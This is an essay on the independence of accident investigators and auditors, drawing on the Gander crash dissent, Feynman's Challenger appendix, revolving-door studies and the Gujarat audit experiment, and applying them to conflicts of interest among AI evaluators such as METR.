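On 12 December 1985, an Arrow Air DC-8 carrying US soldiers home from peacekeeping in the Sinai stopped at Gander to refuel. After takeoff it barely climbed and hit trees about half a mile past the end of the runway, according to Fear of Landing's *Arrow Air flight 1285*. All 248 soldiers and eight crew died, and fire consumed most of the physical evidence. The cockpit voice recorder was defective and had captured nothing. The flight data recorder, an old model due for replacement within weeks, recorded only four measurements, according to New Ulm Journal's *Gander air disaster nears 32nd anniversary* (2017).

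The Canadian Aviation Safety Board published its report three years later. Five members concluded that ice on the wings had probably caused the aircraft to stall, meaning that the wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The other four wrote *Dissenting Opinion* (Bobbia, Filotas and colleagues, 1988), which concluded that a fire had broken out in flight, possibly after a detonation in a cargo hold, and had disabled several systems at once. They restated much of the majority's case to rebut it.

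| Evidence | The majority's explanation | The minority's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the wings | Calculations showed that about a millimetre of ice would have been enough | Two refuellers and four ground handlers noticed no ice on the wings; a Boeing 737 that left shortly before needed no de-icing at its next stop |
| Altitude and heading records | Signs of a stall | Similar altitude fluctuations on earlier take-offs at high weights; a gentle turn |
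| Right outer engine, which was turning more slowly than the others | Either a loss of power in flight or damage from swallowing bits of tree | A loss of power before the aircraft reached the trees |
| Combustion products in victims' bodies | Many victims could have lived for up to five minutes after the crash and inhaled smoke | Some had inhaled smoke before the crash |
| An 11-inch hole in the cabin wall | Damage from the impact | An explosion inside the cabin |

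The absence of visible ice is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can easily overlook a layer a millimetre thick. The minority's objection to the majority's calculations was stronger. The computer models used lift and drag values beyond the tested range. To make the simulated aircraft crash in about the right place, the modellers also had to assume that the pilots held its nose up while it lost speed, even though it would have been shaking in warning. But several witnesses said the real aircraft looked almost level as it crossed the highway beyond the runway.

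The minority's best physical evidence came from the right outer engine. One of its shafts had hardly twisted, whereas the equivalent shafts in the other three engines had twisted by more than 30 degrees, a sign that those engines were spinning fast when they hit the ground. A valve that is normally open only at low power was open and had wood fibres inside, which suggests that the right outer engine was already close to idling when it reached the trees. But the engine's manufacturer found little difference in speed between the engines, while the board's own investigators found a difference of more than 40%.

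But the minority also thought that all four engines might have lost power, and the three twisted shafts are evidence against that. They replied that the difference between the engines could be small in absolute terms if all four were turning slowly. Two drivers directly under the flight path also said that the engines did not sound as if they were running. The minority's explanation is possible, but it relies on witnesses' memories to discount the physical evidence from the shafts.

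The case for a fire was weaker still. Witnesses on the highway had seen a bright glow under the aircraft, and one said it was intense enough to light up the writing on the tail. In a photograph of one piece of fuselage, soot surrounded a window but did not cover the broken edges, so the piece had burned before it broke. The minority concluded that the fire came before the crash. However, firefighters had reported 30 to 40 explosions in the burning wreckage, some of which lifted mounds of rubble, and one of these could have broken the piece after it burned on the ground. An explosives expert working for the insurer thought that a blast had punched the hole in the cabin wall, but laboratory tests found no explosive residue, which the minority blamed on the weather.

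They also described how a bomb or a soldier's souvenir could have got on board. Workers in Cairo had loaded the baggage without military supervision, and only part of it had been inspected. A group calling itself Islamic Jihad claimed responsibility the next day. In 1986, searches of two other military charters turned up explosives or ammunition in the baggage. Nearly all of this evidence shows only that a fire could have started.

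Neither side could settle the matter because most of the wreckage was gone. Investigators had laid it out in a hangar and examined it for several days, but the board had no record of any attempt to reconstruct the aircraft, the usual way to tell a fire in flight from one on the ground. Workers then bulldozed whatever had not gone to the laboratory into piles and later threw it away. The discarded parts apparently included valves that might have shown whether the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing by directing engine thrust forwards, had opened in flight. The minority had to work from hundreds of photographs, most of them unlabelled and unindexed.

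They did propose one test that needed no wreckage. The majority's computer program could also simulate an aircraft whose engines lost power shortly after take-off, and the minority reported that this simulation matched the known facts of the flight better. Having neutral experts run both versions and publish the results would have been more useful than more argument about the photographs.

### Estey's review and the new board

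The Canadian government asked Willard Estey, a retired Supreme Court judge, to review the investigation. He found too little evidence for the majority's conclusion about ice, and even less for a fire or explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Canada Judge Rejects New Gander Crash Probe*. He found support for some of the majority's lesser conclusions, but almost none for any of the minority's. He advised against reopening the investigation because it would only produce "the same lonely result".

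Estey therefore agreed with the minority that the majority had not proved its case, but rejected their alternative explanation. If the minority had concluded only that the cause was unknown and that the board had thrown away the evidence needed to find it, his review would have supported them on the main point. By insisting on a fire, they made their dissent easier for the majority to attack and gave the public a dramatic theory with little evidence for it.

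Robin Tallon, a US congressman, quoted the dissent in the House of Representatives in July 1989. The four members had written that the fire "may have been associated with" a detonation. In *Gander, Newfoundland, Crash Remains a Mystery to Canadian and American Public*, Tallon (1989) cited their work in a letter to the defence secretary as part of the "substantial evidence" that terrorists had targeted the plane. By then, 75 families of the dead had formed a group that accused both governments of a cover-up. Some of their questions were reasonable, such as why nobody had reassembled the aircraft, but many rested on unproven allegations.

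The disagreement hurt the board even before the dissent was published. In May 1988, two Canadian newspapers reported that a split over the draft had led the board's chairman to resign (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1988). Secrecy made the damage worse, because readers learned that the board was divided months before they could read either side's reasons.

The split probably also weakened a safety warning, because pilots and airlines had less reason to take the danger of ice seriously while the board was publicly arguing about whether ice had mattered at all. In March 1989, three months after the report came out, an Air Ontario jet crashed on take-off at Dryden, Ontario, with ice and snow on its wings, and 24 people died. A unanimous report on Gander might not have prevented this. On 29 March, 19 days after the crash, the government appointed a judge to investigate it (Moshansky 1992). The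 appointment was not necessarily a criticism of the board, because Canada had used judges for earlier accidents.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada was created on 29 March 1990 (Transportation Safety Board of Canada, 2015). Wings' *The Transportation Safety Board* attributes its creation partly to criticism of the Gander investigation. The New Ulm Journal presents the board as the government's response to Estey's review, but the transport minister was already defending the plan in Parliament on 17 April 1989, before Estey reported. The minister argued that people who investigated shipping and railway accidents should have no connection with those who set the safety rules. Gander was one reason for the change, but the government also wanted a single independent agency for several kinds of transport.

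The Canadian Transportation Accident Investigation and Safety Board Act Review Commission's *Advancing Safety* (1994) found that the new agency had put up barriers between board members and investigators in the name of independence. The law also gave the agency's directors of investigations "exclusive" authority to investigate, and the reviewers worried that this might let the directors control what information reached the board. Such a rule would make public splits less likely, but partly because members would find it harder to discover that an investigation had gone wrong.

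The Gander dissent exposed a weak finding and damaged the board, but the board would have been in trouble without it. The board had spent three years on an explanation that an outside judge found unproven, and had discarded most of the evidence. A unanimous report would have hidden these problems for longer.

### Feynman's separate inquiries

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but cold rubber is slow to spring back into a gap. The temperature on launch day was 29°F, while the previous coldest launch had been at 53°F.

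President Reagan set up the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident by an executive order of 3 February, according to the commission's report. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, chaired it, with the astronaut Neil Armstrong as his deputy. The members included Sally Ride, an astronaut who still worked for NASA, and Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general. Feynman (1987) believed that every other member had some connection that limited what they could say, while he was "apparently invincible".

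Feynman was freer than most, though he too had connections to NASA. Its acting head, William Graham, was a former student of his and had recruited him. His employer, the California Institute of Technology, ran the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Both connections helped him. Engineers at the laboratory briefed him the day before the commission first met, and he recorded in the second line of his notes that hot gas had scorched the O-rings on earlier flights. When Rogers wanted him to wait several days for the investigation to start, Graham arranged briefings at NASA headquarters.

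Feynman disliked learning from official presentations. He asked NASA how quickly the rubber recovered its shape in the cold. The answer came back through several layers of management and gave figures for recovery over hours, but the joint opened in a fraction of a second. So he clamped a piece of the rubber, put it in iced water during a public hearing and showed that it did not spring back. Kutyna had given him the idea by asking what cold did to rubber.

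After the other commission members left the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, Feynman stayed to talk to the people who did the work. A manager complained that workers had ignored the manual while forcing a used booster section back into a round shape, and said he had reprimanded them. The foreman had not heard of any reprimand, and the workers had done exactly what the manual prescribed. If the commission had interviewed only the manager, it would have recorded a discipline problem instead of a faulty manual.

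By then the commission knew that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had opposed the launch and that their managers had overruled them. Feynman wanted to know whether engineers and managers disagreed as badly elsewhere in NASA. At the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, he asked to meet engineers for the shuttle's main engines without their managers present, but managers came anyway. He had each person write down the chance that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail. Three engineers gave answers of about 1 in 200. A manager wrote that he could not quantify it, then, when Feynman pressed him, said 1 in 100,000.

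Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the appendix he wrote for the commission's report, collected a wider range of estimates:

| Source of the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a flight to fail |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
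| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

For the shuttle as a whole, Feynman reported that engineers estimated the risk of losing it on a flight at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA's range safety officer had instead started from the record of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, about 1 in 25 of which had failed. Feynman thought that mature designs might fail half as often and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

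He made a similar calculation for the main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half, after engineers had fixed many early faults. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per flight, so his guess works out to one surprise per engine every 500 flights. This doesn't include the problems that NASA knew about but had not solved.

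The contrast between engineers and managers is less clear than Feynman's description of the Marshall meeting suggests. Only four people wrote down an estimate there, and his two accounts give slightly different figures for the engineers. The estimate from Rocketdyne's engineers was also closer, as a ratio, to that of NASA's managers than to those of the engineers at Marshall. The Rocketdyne engineers may have known the engines better or been reluctant to criticise their own product.

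Later flights supported the engineers' estimate for the whole shuttle. NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, in the 135 missions it flew before retiring the fleet in 2011, which makes the estimate of 1 in 100,000 untenable. The flights are much weaker evidence about the engine estimates. No main-engine failure destroyed a shuttle, but even if the risk of such a failure had been 1 in 200 per flight, NASA would have had about an even chance of completing 135 flights without one.

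Feynman also examined the shuttle's flight computers and software, and found that engineers and managers there communicated well and had not relaxed their standards. This makes his criticism of the rest of NASA more believable, because it shows that his method could produce a favourable finding.

### The dispute over the appendix

Feynman sent his findings to Alton Keel, the commission's executive officer, who said he would show them to everyone. Feynman later found that neither Ride nor any other commissioner he asked had seen them. Keel then said he had shown them to the staff, but the staff had not seen them either. When the commissioners finally received copies, they liked much of what they read. But they were spending their meetings on the wording of the existing draft, so the findings became an appendix. Keel crossed out whole passages, saying they repeated the main report.

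Rogers also proposed a tenth recommendation, that the government and the nation should continue to support NASA. Feynman objected that the commission had never discussed the subject and that its task was to explain the accident. Rogers told him the other members had all agreed by telephone. When Feynman called three of them, two had never heard of the recommendation.

Feynman then sent Rogers a telegram asking him to remove Feynman's signature from the report unless Rogers dropped the recommendation and printed the appendix as it stood before Keel's cuts. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* describes this as a threat to resign, but Feynman's account mentions only the signature. Under the compromise they reached, the appendix went in and the recommendation became a closing thought in which the commission "urges" support for NASA. Keel asked for "strongly urges", but Feynman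 refused.

Feynman did not dispute the commission's account of the leaking joint, and he signed the main report. His appendix dissented on how much else was wrong with NASA and how far to trust its risk estimates. He had more leverage than most investigators would have, because the public knew him from the iced-water experiment, newspapers wanted to talk to him, and he could have published his findings himself. A less famous member with the same evidence might have had to accept Keel's cuts.

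### What the House committee disputed

The House Committee on Science and Technology, which oversaw NASA, held hearings with 60 witnesses and published its own report, *Investigation of the Challenger Accident*, in October 1986. The committee had full access to the commission's database, so its members could check the commission's conclusions against the original documents. The report agrees with the commission on the physical cause and on most other points.

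The main disagreement was over why NASA had kept flying with a bad joint. The commission blamed a flawed decision-making process, in which the engineers' warnings on the night before the launch never reached NASA's most senior managers. The committee accepted that Marshall should have passed those warnings on, but thought the fundamental problem was years of poor technical decisions. Information about the joint had reached every level of shuttle management, including in a detailed briefing at headquarters. NASA's managers had not taken it seriously enough, and chose to keep flying during a 27-month programme of repairs.

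Feynman shared the commission's emphasis on communication, and wrote that no information was coming up from the engineers to the management. Yet his own experience supports the committee, because it shows that someone at headquarters had the information and drew the wrong conclusion from it. In his first week on the commission, an official at headquarters gave him a detailed history of the O-ring problem. The last page of the briefing called the weakness of the seal "most critical" and, a few lines later, said that it was safe to keep flying.

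Both explanations are probably right, since communication failed on the night before the launch and judgement had failed for several years before that. The committee's explanation matters more for preventing another accident, because extra reporting does not help managers who already have the facts. The committee even thought that NASA circulated so much information that people could not pick out what was important.

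The committee also worried more than the commission had about the main engines, and wanted NASA to consider running them above 104% of their rated power only in emergencies. This fits Feynman's report in his appendix that cracks seemed to form in some turbine blades about twice as fast at 109%. The committee judged shuttle landings to be risky even in ideal conditions. It found no evidence for the commission's suggestion that NASA had been keeping astronauts out of management, although it agreed that NASA had not encouraged them to apply.

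The committee had authorised the shuttle's funding, so it was not a neutral reviewer. It nevertheless found that Congress and the White House had helped create the pressure for 24 flights a year, which had directly contributed to unsafe launches. According to Physics Today, the commission's report, by contrast, described NASA's budget limits and conflicting goals only as "undercurrents". NASA agreed to all of the committee's more than one hundred recommendations, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

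### Evidence, tests and the right to publish

Feynman and the four Canadians all looked beyond the summaries that investigators or officials had prepared for them. Feynman could question the engineers again, but the Canadians often had only photographs of parts that no longer existed. They could still find faults in the majority's reasoning, but they had little chance of proving their own explanation. The House committee was better placed than the Canadians, even though it started after the commission had finished, because the commission had kept its records in searchable form.

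A dissent is also more useful if the dissenters say what would prove them wrong. Feynman expected to find the same gap between engineers and managers in other parts of the shuttle programme, and reported that he did not find it in the software. The Gander dissenters proposed a fire that could account for a glow, a slow engine, open thrust reversers and contradictory flap settings. They regarded this as a strength, but a fire that can damage almost any system fits almost any wreckage. Their alternative simulation of the flight was much more valuable, because someone else could have checked it.

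Publishing both sides of a disagreement lets outsiders judge it. Estey could compare two full sets of reasons at Gander, and readers of the Challenger report could compare Feynman's estimates with NASA's. METR's team was also divided over its November estimate for Anthropic, but readers don't learn what the minority concluded. A short signed statement from anyone who disagreed would help, even if Anthropic redacted some of the evidence in it.

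### The Columbia board's charter

After the shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, NASA set up an investigation board whose charter made it answer to NASA. Sixteen House Democrats wrote to President Bush that it had the "appearance of a non-independent board controlled by NASA" (Los Angeles Times, 2003). NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, promised new members without specific ties to the agency. One of the critics called this a step in the right direction but not enough, according to SpaceRef's *Gordon Says Columbia Commission Changes Short of Goal* (2003), and the group held up the Challenger commission's charter as a model.

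Republicans soon joined in. Los Angeles Times' *Columbia Panel Autonomy Avowed* reports that they wanted the board's findings to go directly to the president and Congress, and wanted NASA to extend the board's 60-day deadline. According to SpaceNews, NASA then removed any requirement for the chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, to coordinate with the agency or wait for its approval. Fox News' *Rules Governing Columbia Investigative Board Changed to Reflect Independence From NASA* describes a revised charter that gave the board final authority over the NASA staff who helped it and let it use people from outside the agency. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board announced that Gehman had also added Sheila Widnall, a turbulence expert from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She had government experience, having previously run the Air Force, but did not work for NASA.

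These changes took less than three weeks, so they came early enough to affect how the board gathered its evidence. Feynman had won his argument only at the end of the Challenger inquiry, when the commission just had to decide what to print.

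## Investigators' careers and who pays them

Feynman could threaten to withdraw his signature because neither NASA nor the commission controlled his career. Most investigators will eventually need another job, and the organisations they have investigated are often the employers who most value their knowledge. This is also true of AI evaluators, but nobody has measured how it affects their work. The best evidence comes from other occupations, where researchers have compared people's decisions with the jobs they later took.

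### Two predictions about the revolving door

Critics of the revolving door usually predict that it makes officials lenient, because an official who hopes to work for a company, or for the law firm that represents it, has a reason not to antagonise it. Economists call this the rent-seeking hypothesis.

The rival prediction, known as the human capital hypothesis, is that officials work harder. If employers want people who understand the rules and can use them, officials can demonstrate that ability by bringing tough, well-prepared cases. In a less flattering variant, called regulatory schooling, officials favour complicated rules because complexity makes their own knowledge more valuable.

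Counting how many people change sides doesn't show which of these predictions is right. A list of Japanese nuclear officials who took industry posts, for example, is compatible with all of them. Researchers need to know who made each decision and where that person went to work afterwards. Comparing officials who left with those who stayed then shows whether the leavers were tougher on average. To detect favouritism, researchers have to compare how the same official treated a future employer and everyone else, allowing for the possibility that the future employer simply had better cases. The two comparisons may give different results for the same person, because an official can be tough on average and still go easy on one company.

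Researchers also need an independent measure of the right decision, since a lenient decision may be correct. Evidence about cases that an official quietly dropped is the hardest to obtain.

### Lawyers, patent examiners, analysts and bank regulators

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced the careers of 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases over misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study 196 were still at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere. The study used three signs of toughness: the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

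In cases that involved damages, lawyers who later joined law firms won larger damages than their colleagues, but they did not differ on the other two measures. The pattern was stronger among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers whose firms were in the middle of the range for this specialisation, those whose firms were at the 75th percentile won 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

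This supports the human capital hypothesis, although better lawyers may simply win more and get better offers. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education, experience and each lawyer's likelihood of leaving, and the result held. They also found some signs of rent seeking. On some measures, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when the firms they joined had many former SEC staff. Connections would probably be most valuable in these cases.

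The study's main weakness is that it covers only cases the SEC filed. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his organisation had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before litigation. deHaan and colleagues tried to test for this indirectly by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC would find hard to drop. They found no difference, but this is a weak substitute for examining the dropped cases. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still described the research on SEC staff as inconclusive.

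Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The study covered just over a million applications, about 7% of which went to examiners who later left to represent applicants, nearly all at law firms that file patents. These examiners' grant rate was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for the firms that later hired them, an increase of 12.6% to 17.6%.

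Tabakovic and Wollmann could rule out several innocent explanations. The patent office allocates applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners could not pick easy ones from a favoured firm. The study also compared decisions made by the same examiner, and the same firm's results across different examiners. The extra patents also seem to have been of lower quality, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often.

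The leniency also extended to firms that might have hired the examiner but didn't. Most people care about a job's location, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other law firms in the eventual employer's postal district. In the most demanding analysis, examiners' grant rate was 5 percentage points higher for those firms and about 8.5 points higher for the eventual employer. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed did not. Examiners choose a university long before they see any application, so admiration for a firm's work can't explain this preference. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

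Credit-rating analysts judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and some later go to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, before and during the period leading up to the move. The analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not of the other companies they covered. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in ratings, which is modest.

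According to ProMarket, *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) found that analysts who left for investment banks were more accurate than their peers. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that the paper also found a similar bias towards future employers. An agency that fired everyone likely to leave would therefore remove the bias but also lose some of its more accurate analysts.

The evidence on bank regulators is the least direct. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 CVs of current and former US regulators, collected from a professional networking site. The researchers reasoned that if regulators went easy on banks in exchange for jobs, fewer of them would leave for the private sector when enforcement was strict. Instead, more left at those times, although the number joining the regulatory agencies rose by even more.

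Lucca and colleagues interpret this as support for regulatory schooling. But strict enforcement also gives banks a reason to hire people who understand regulators, whether or not those people were strict themselves. The study is good evidence against a general exchange of leniency for jobs, but it does not link any individual's decisions to a later job, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out favouritism by individual regulators.

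### Why the results differ

| Occupation | Possible later employer | Form a favour could take | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC trial lawyer | Law firm that defends companies | Milder charges in a public case | Tougher on average |
| Patent examiner | Law firm that files applications | One more patent among thousands | Lenient to future and possible employers |
| Credit-rating analyst | Company the analyst rates | A slightly higher rating | Slightly lenient to the future employer |
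| Bank regulator | Bank | Weaker enforcement | No sign of leniency in overall job moves |

The difference is partly due to what the employers want. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC loses little when an SEC lawyer is tough, because its client pays the damages and strict enforcement brings it more business. Toughness also shows that the lawyer is good at the job. A patent firm wants its applications to succeed, so an examiner who keeps rejecting them is a nuisance to the firm, even if the examiner is skilled.

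Secrecy and discretion probably matter as well. SEC cases are public, and the other side has its own lawyers. A patent examiner's supervisor has to approve each decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a rubber stamp. Each letter's cover sheet names both the examiner and the law firm, so the firm knows which examiner made a decision in its favor. The pay gap is also considerable. An examiner with two years' experience earned about $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a patent attorney could start on as much as $160,000.

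The studies also used different comparisons. deHaan and colleagues mostly tested whether people who left were tough in general, while the patent and rating studies tested whether such people favoured a particular employer. If SEC lawyers had been tough on most defendants but slightly gentle with a future employer's clients, the main SEC results could have looked much the same.

Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) argue in *Leave the Door Open?* that the debate wrongly treats the revolving door as a single practice, and that rules should depend on context. The differences between these occupations support their view. An AI investigator partly resembles both the SEC lawyer and the patent examiner. The main findings are public, and discovering something the developer missed is an excellent way to show skill. But there are few possible employers, any of which could be investigated next, and much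 of the work consists of small choices that outsiders don't see. If career hopes affect AI investigations, they are more likely to influence what investigators emphasize, how hard they argue over a redaction, and which questions they pursue than to lead to a false statement of fact.

### The Gujarat experiment

An investigator's next fee is a more immediate incentive than a future job. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

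Under the old system's rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their licence for an inaccurate report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the old system. For the rest, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

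- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

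Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to some plants in the old system. The two sets of readings could then show how often auditors were wrong under each arrangement.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that the engineers placed there | 19% | 14% |
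| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Honest measurement error would not put so many readings just under the limit.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system than at one in the other system. This is probably the most useful result for anyone designing an inquiry, because it shows that the reform didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

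Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% cut in air and water pollution. Most of the improvement was in water, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for much of the average difference. Limiting the influence of their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine. The dirtiest plants cleaned up most, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants.

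Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and thought some would fail alone. Without random assignment, for instance, an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Weaker evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy helped. When it began, at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Something else could have changed at the same time, but it's hard to think of what. Repeat readings tentatively seem to have helped too, since auditors whose readings had recently been repeated became more accurate even at plants in the old system.

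Gujarat extended the reforms across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor regulators can influence who audits a plant.

### Ties between AI evaluators and developers

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies.

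METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. News of the appointment came on 9 September, two weeks after METR published its findings. An investigator whose spouse already sat on the board would have had a clear conflict of interest, so the timing matters. But organisations usually discuss board appointments for some time before announcing them, and METR's reply, as Curi reports it, does not cover when those discussions began. There is no evidence that the marriage affected the report, which contradicts OpenAI on two important points. Still, readers should not have to work out for themselves whether it did.

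Christiano has had links with a developer, an evaluator and a government tester. He led safety research at OpenAI, founded the research centre from which METR grew, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US institute now called CAISI. Evaluators also recruit from one another. By late November, METR listed Ryan Greenblatt, who had joined the Hugging Face inquiry from Redwood, among its technical staff.

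These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have counted moves between AI developers, evaluators and government institutes. Such counts exist for rating agencies. The New Republic's *Why Credit Rating Agencies Go Easy* reports that since January 2006, 82 analysts had left Moody's, 24 had left Fitch and 23 had left Standard & Poor's for companies they had helped to rate. Without similar figures for AI, we cannot know whether the known moves are exceptions or the normal career path.

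AI companies and safety officials defend the moves by saying that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is a reasonable argument for hiring former staff. The closest evidence comes from a smaller part of the SEC study, covering 195 pairings of lawyers and cases. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms got results no different from their colleagues'. But they had not usually come from the companies they were suing, and did not necessarily own shares in them. A former employee of an AI developer may hold shares in it worth more than several years' salary at an evaluator. The small size of the field is a poor reason to let such a person lead an inquiry into that developer.

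METR's funding is more independent of frontier AI companies than its staff's social connections are. It is funded by foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It says its base salaries are "competitive with top AI labs" (METR), which should make its staff less eager to leave, although developers can offer shares on top of salary.

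METR acknowledges that it uses "significant free tokens" from developers for evaluations, research and engineering. At OpenAI it used about $400,000 worth in six days. Nothing suggests that a company has threatened to withdraw free tokens over an unwelcome report, but a company wouldn't need to, because METR knows that losing them would make a large part of its research more expensive. Free tokens are also harder for outsiders to assess than fees, since METR describes them only in general terms and doesn't disclose how much each company gives. If METR published an annual figure for each developer alongside its own budget, readers could see whether the dependence is trivial.

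### Rules about people

No study has tested whether AI evaluators are lenient toward future employers, or whether any rule would prevent it. Such a study probably won't appear soon, because there have been few investigations, each covered a different event, and there was usually no second measurement to show which findings were too lenient. Evidence from other occupations can still indicate which rules address the right problem.

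The SEC's one-year cooling-off period stops former senior officials from appearing before the agency for clients. When Robert Khuzami, its former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, POGO pointed out that he might still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes. Such a rule limits how former officials use their connections, but does little about favours they did before leaving, which the patent and rating studies found.

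A ban on working for anyone they have investigated would address those favours directly. Sheila Bair, a former head of the US agency that insures bank deposits, wanted such a ban for financial regulators, lasting for life, according to PBS. Amit Seru, one of the researchers who studied bank regulators' careers, doubted that the revolving door was in itself to blame for weak regulation. Keeping staff has already become harder. About 88% of people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. People with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* relays the researchers' warning that limits on moving could make recruitment and retention harder still. Tabakovic and Wollmann are equally cautious, despite their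 own results.

Their findings also suggest that a narrow ban would miss much of the problem, since examiners favoured even firms that only might have hired them. In AI, an evaluator barred from joining OpenAI could still try to please Anthropic in the hope of a job there, while a ban covering every frontier developer would close off most of the well-paid work in the field. A sensible compromise would be to bar only the people who lead an inquiry from joining the developer they have just investigated, for one year. This would be a small burden and would remove the most obvious temptation.

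Recusal, where a person with a conflict steps aside, suits ties that everyone knows about at the start. Rating analysts inflated only their future employers' ratings, so taking an analyst off a company as soon as they discuss a job there would protect that company's rating and let the analyst keep rating others. Recusal does not help when someone hopes for a job but hasn't applied for it. Some AI safety organisations already have recusal rules for personal relationships. Apart Research (2025), for example, requires staff to disclose romantic relationships that create a conflict, and its policy covers hiring and grant decisions.

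Full recusal may be impractical for an inquiry with three investigators. A colleague with no tie to the developer could instead make the final decision on disputed wording and redactions. METR has admitted that its need for good relations with companies influenced such decisions, so an independent person would help most there.

Disclosure is easier, and METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in the relevant report. None of the career studies tested whether disclosure improves behavior, but one was possible because US law has required rating agencies since 2010 to reveal when analysts join companies they helped to rate. Agencies must also review the ratings those analysts gave. AI evaluators could adopt both rules voluntarily. They could publish where lead investigators go to work in the two years after a report, and have someone else re-examine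 the evidence if one of them joins the developer.

### Rules about money and assignment

Pooled funding and random assignment have better evidence than any of the rules about people, because Duflo and colleagues tested them in an experiment with a comparison group. But the researchers tested both measures together with repeat checks and, eventually, a bonus for accuracy, so an AI scheme that adopted only pooled funding could not count on the same result.

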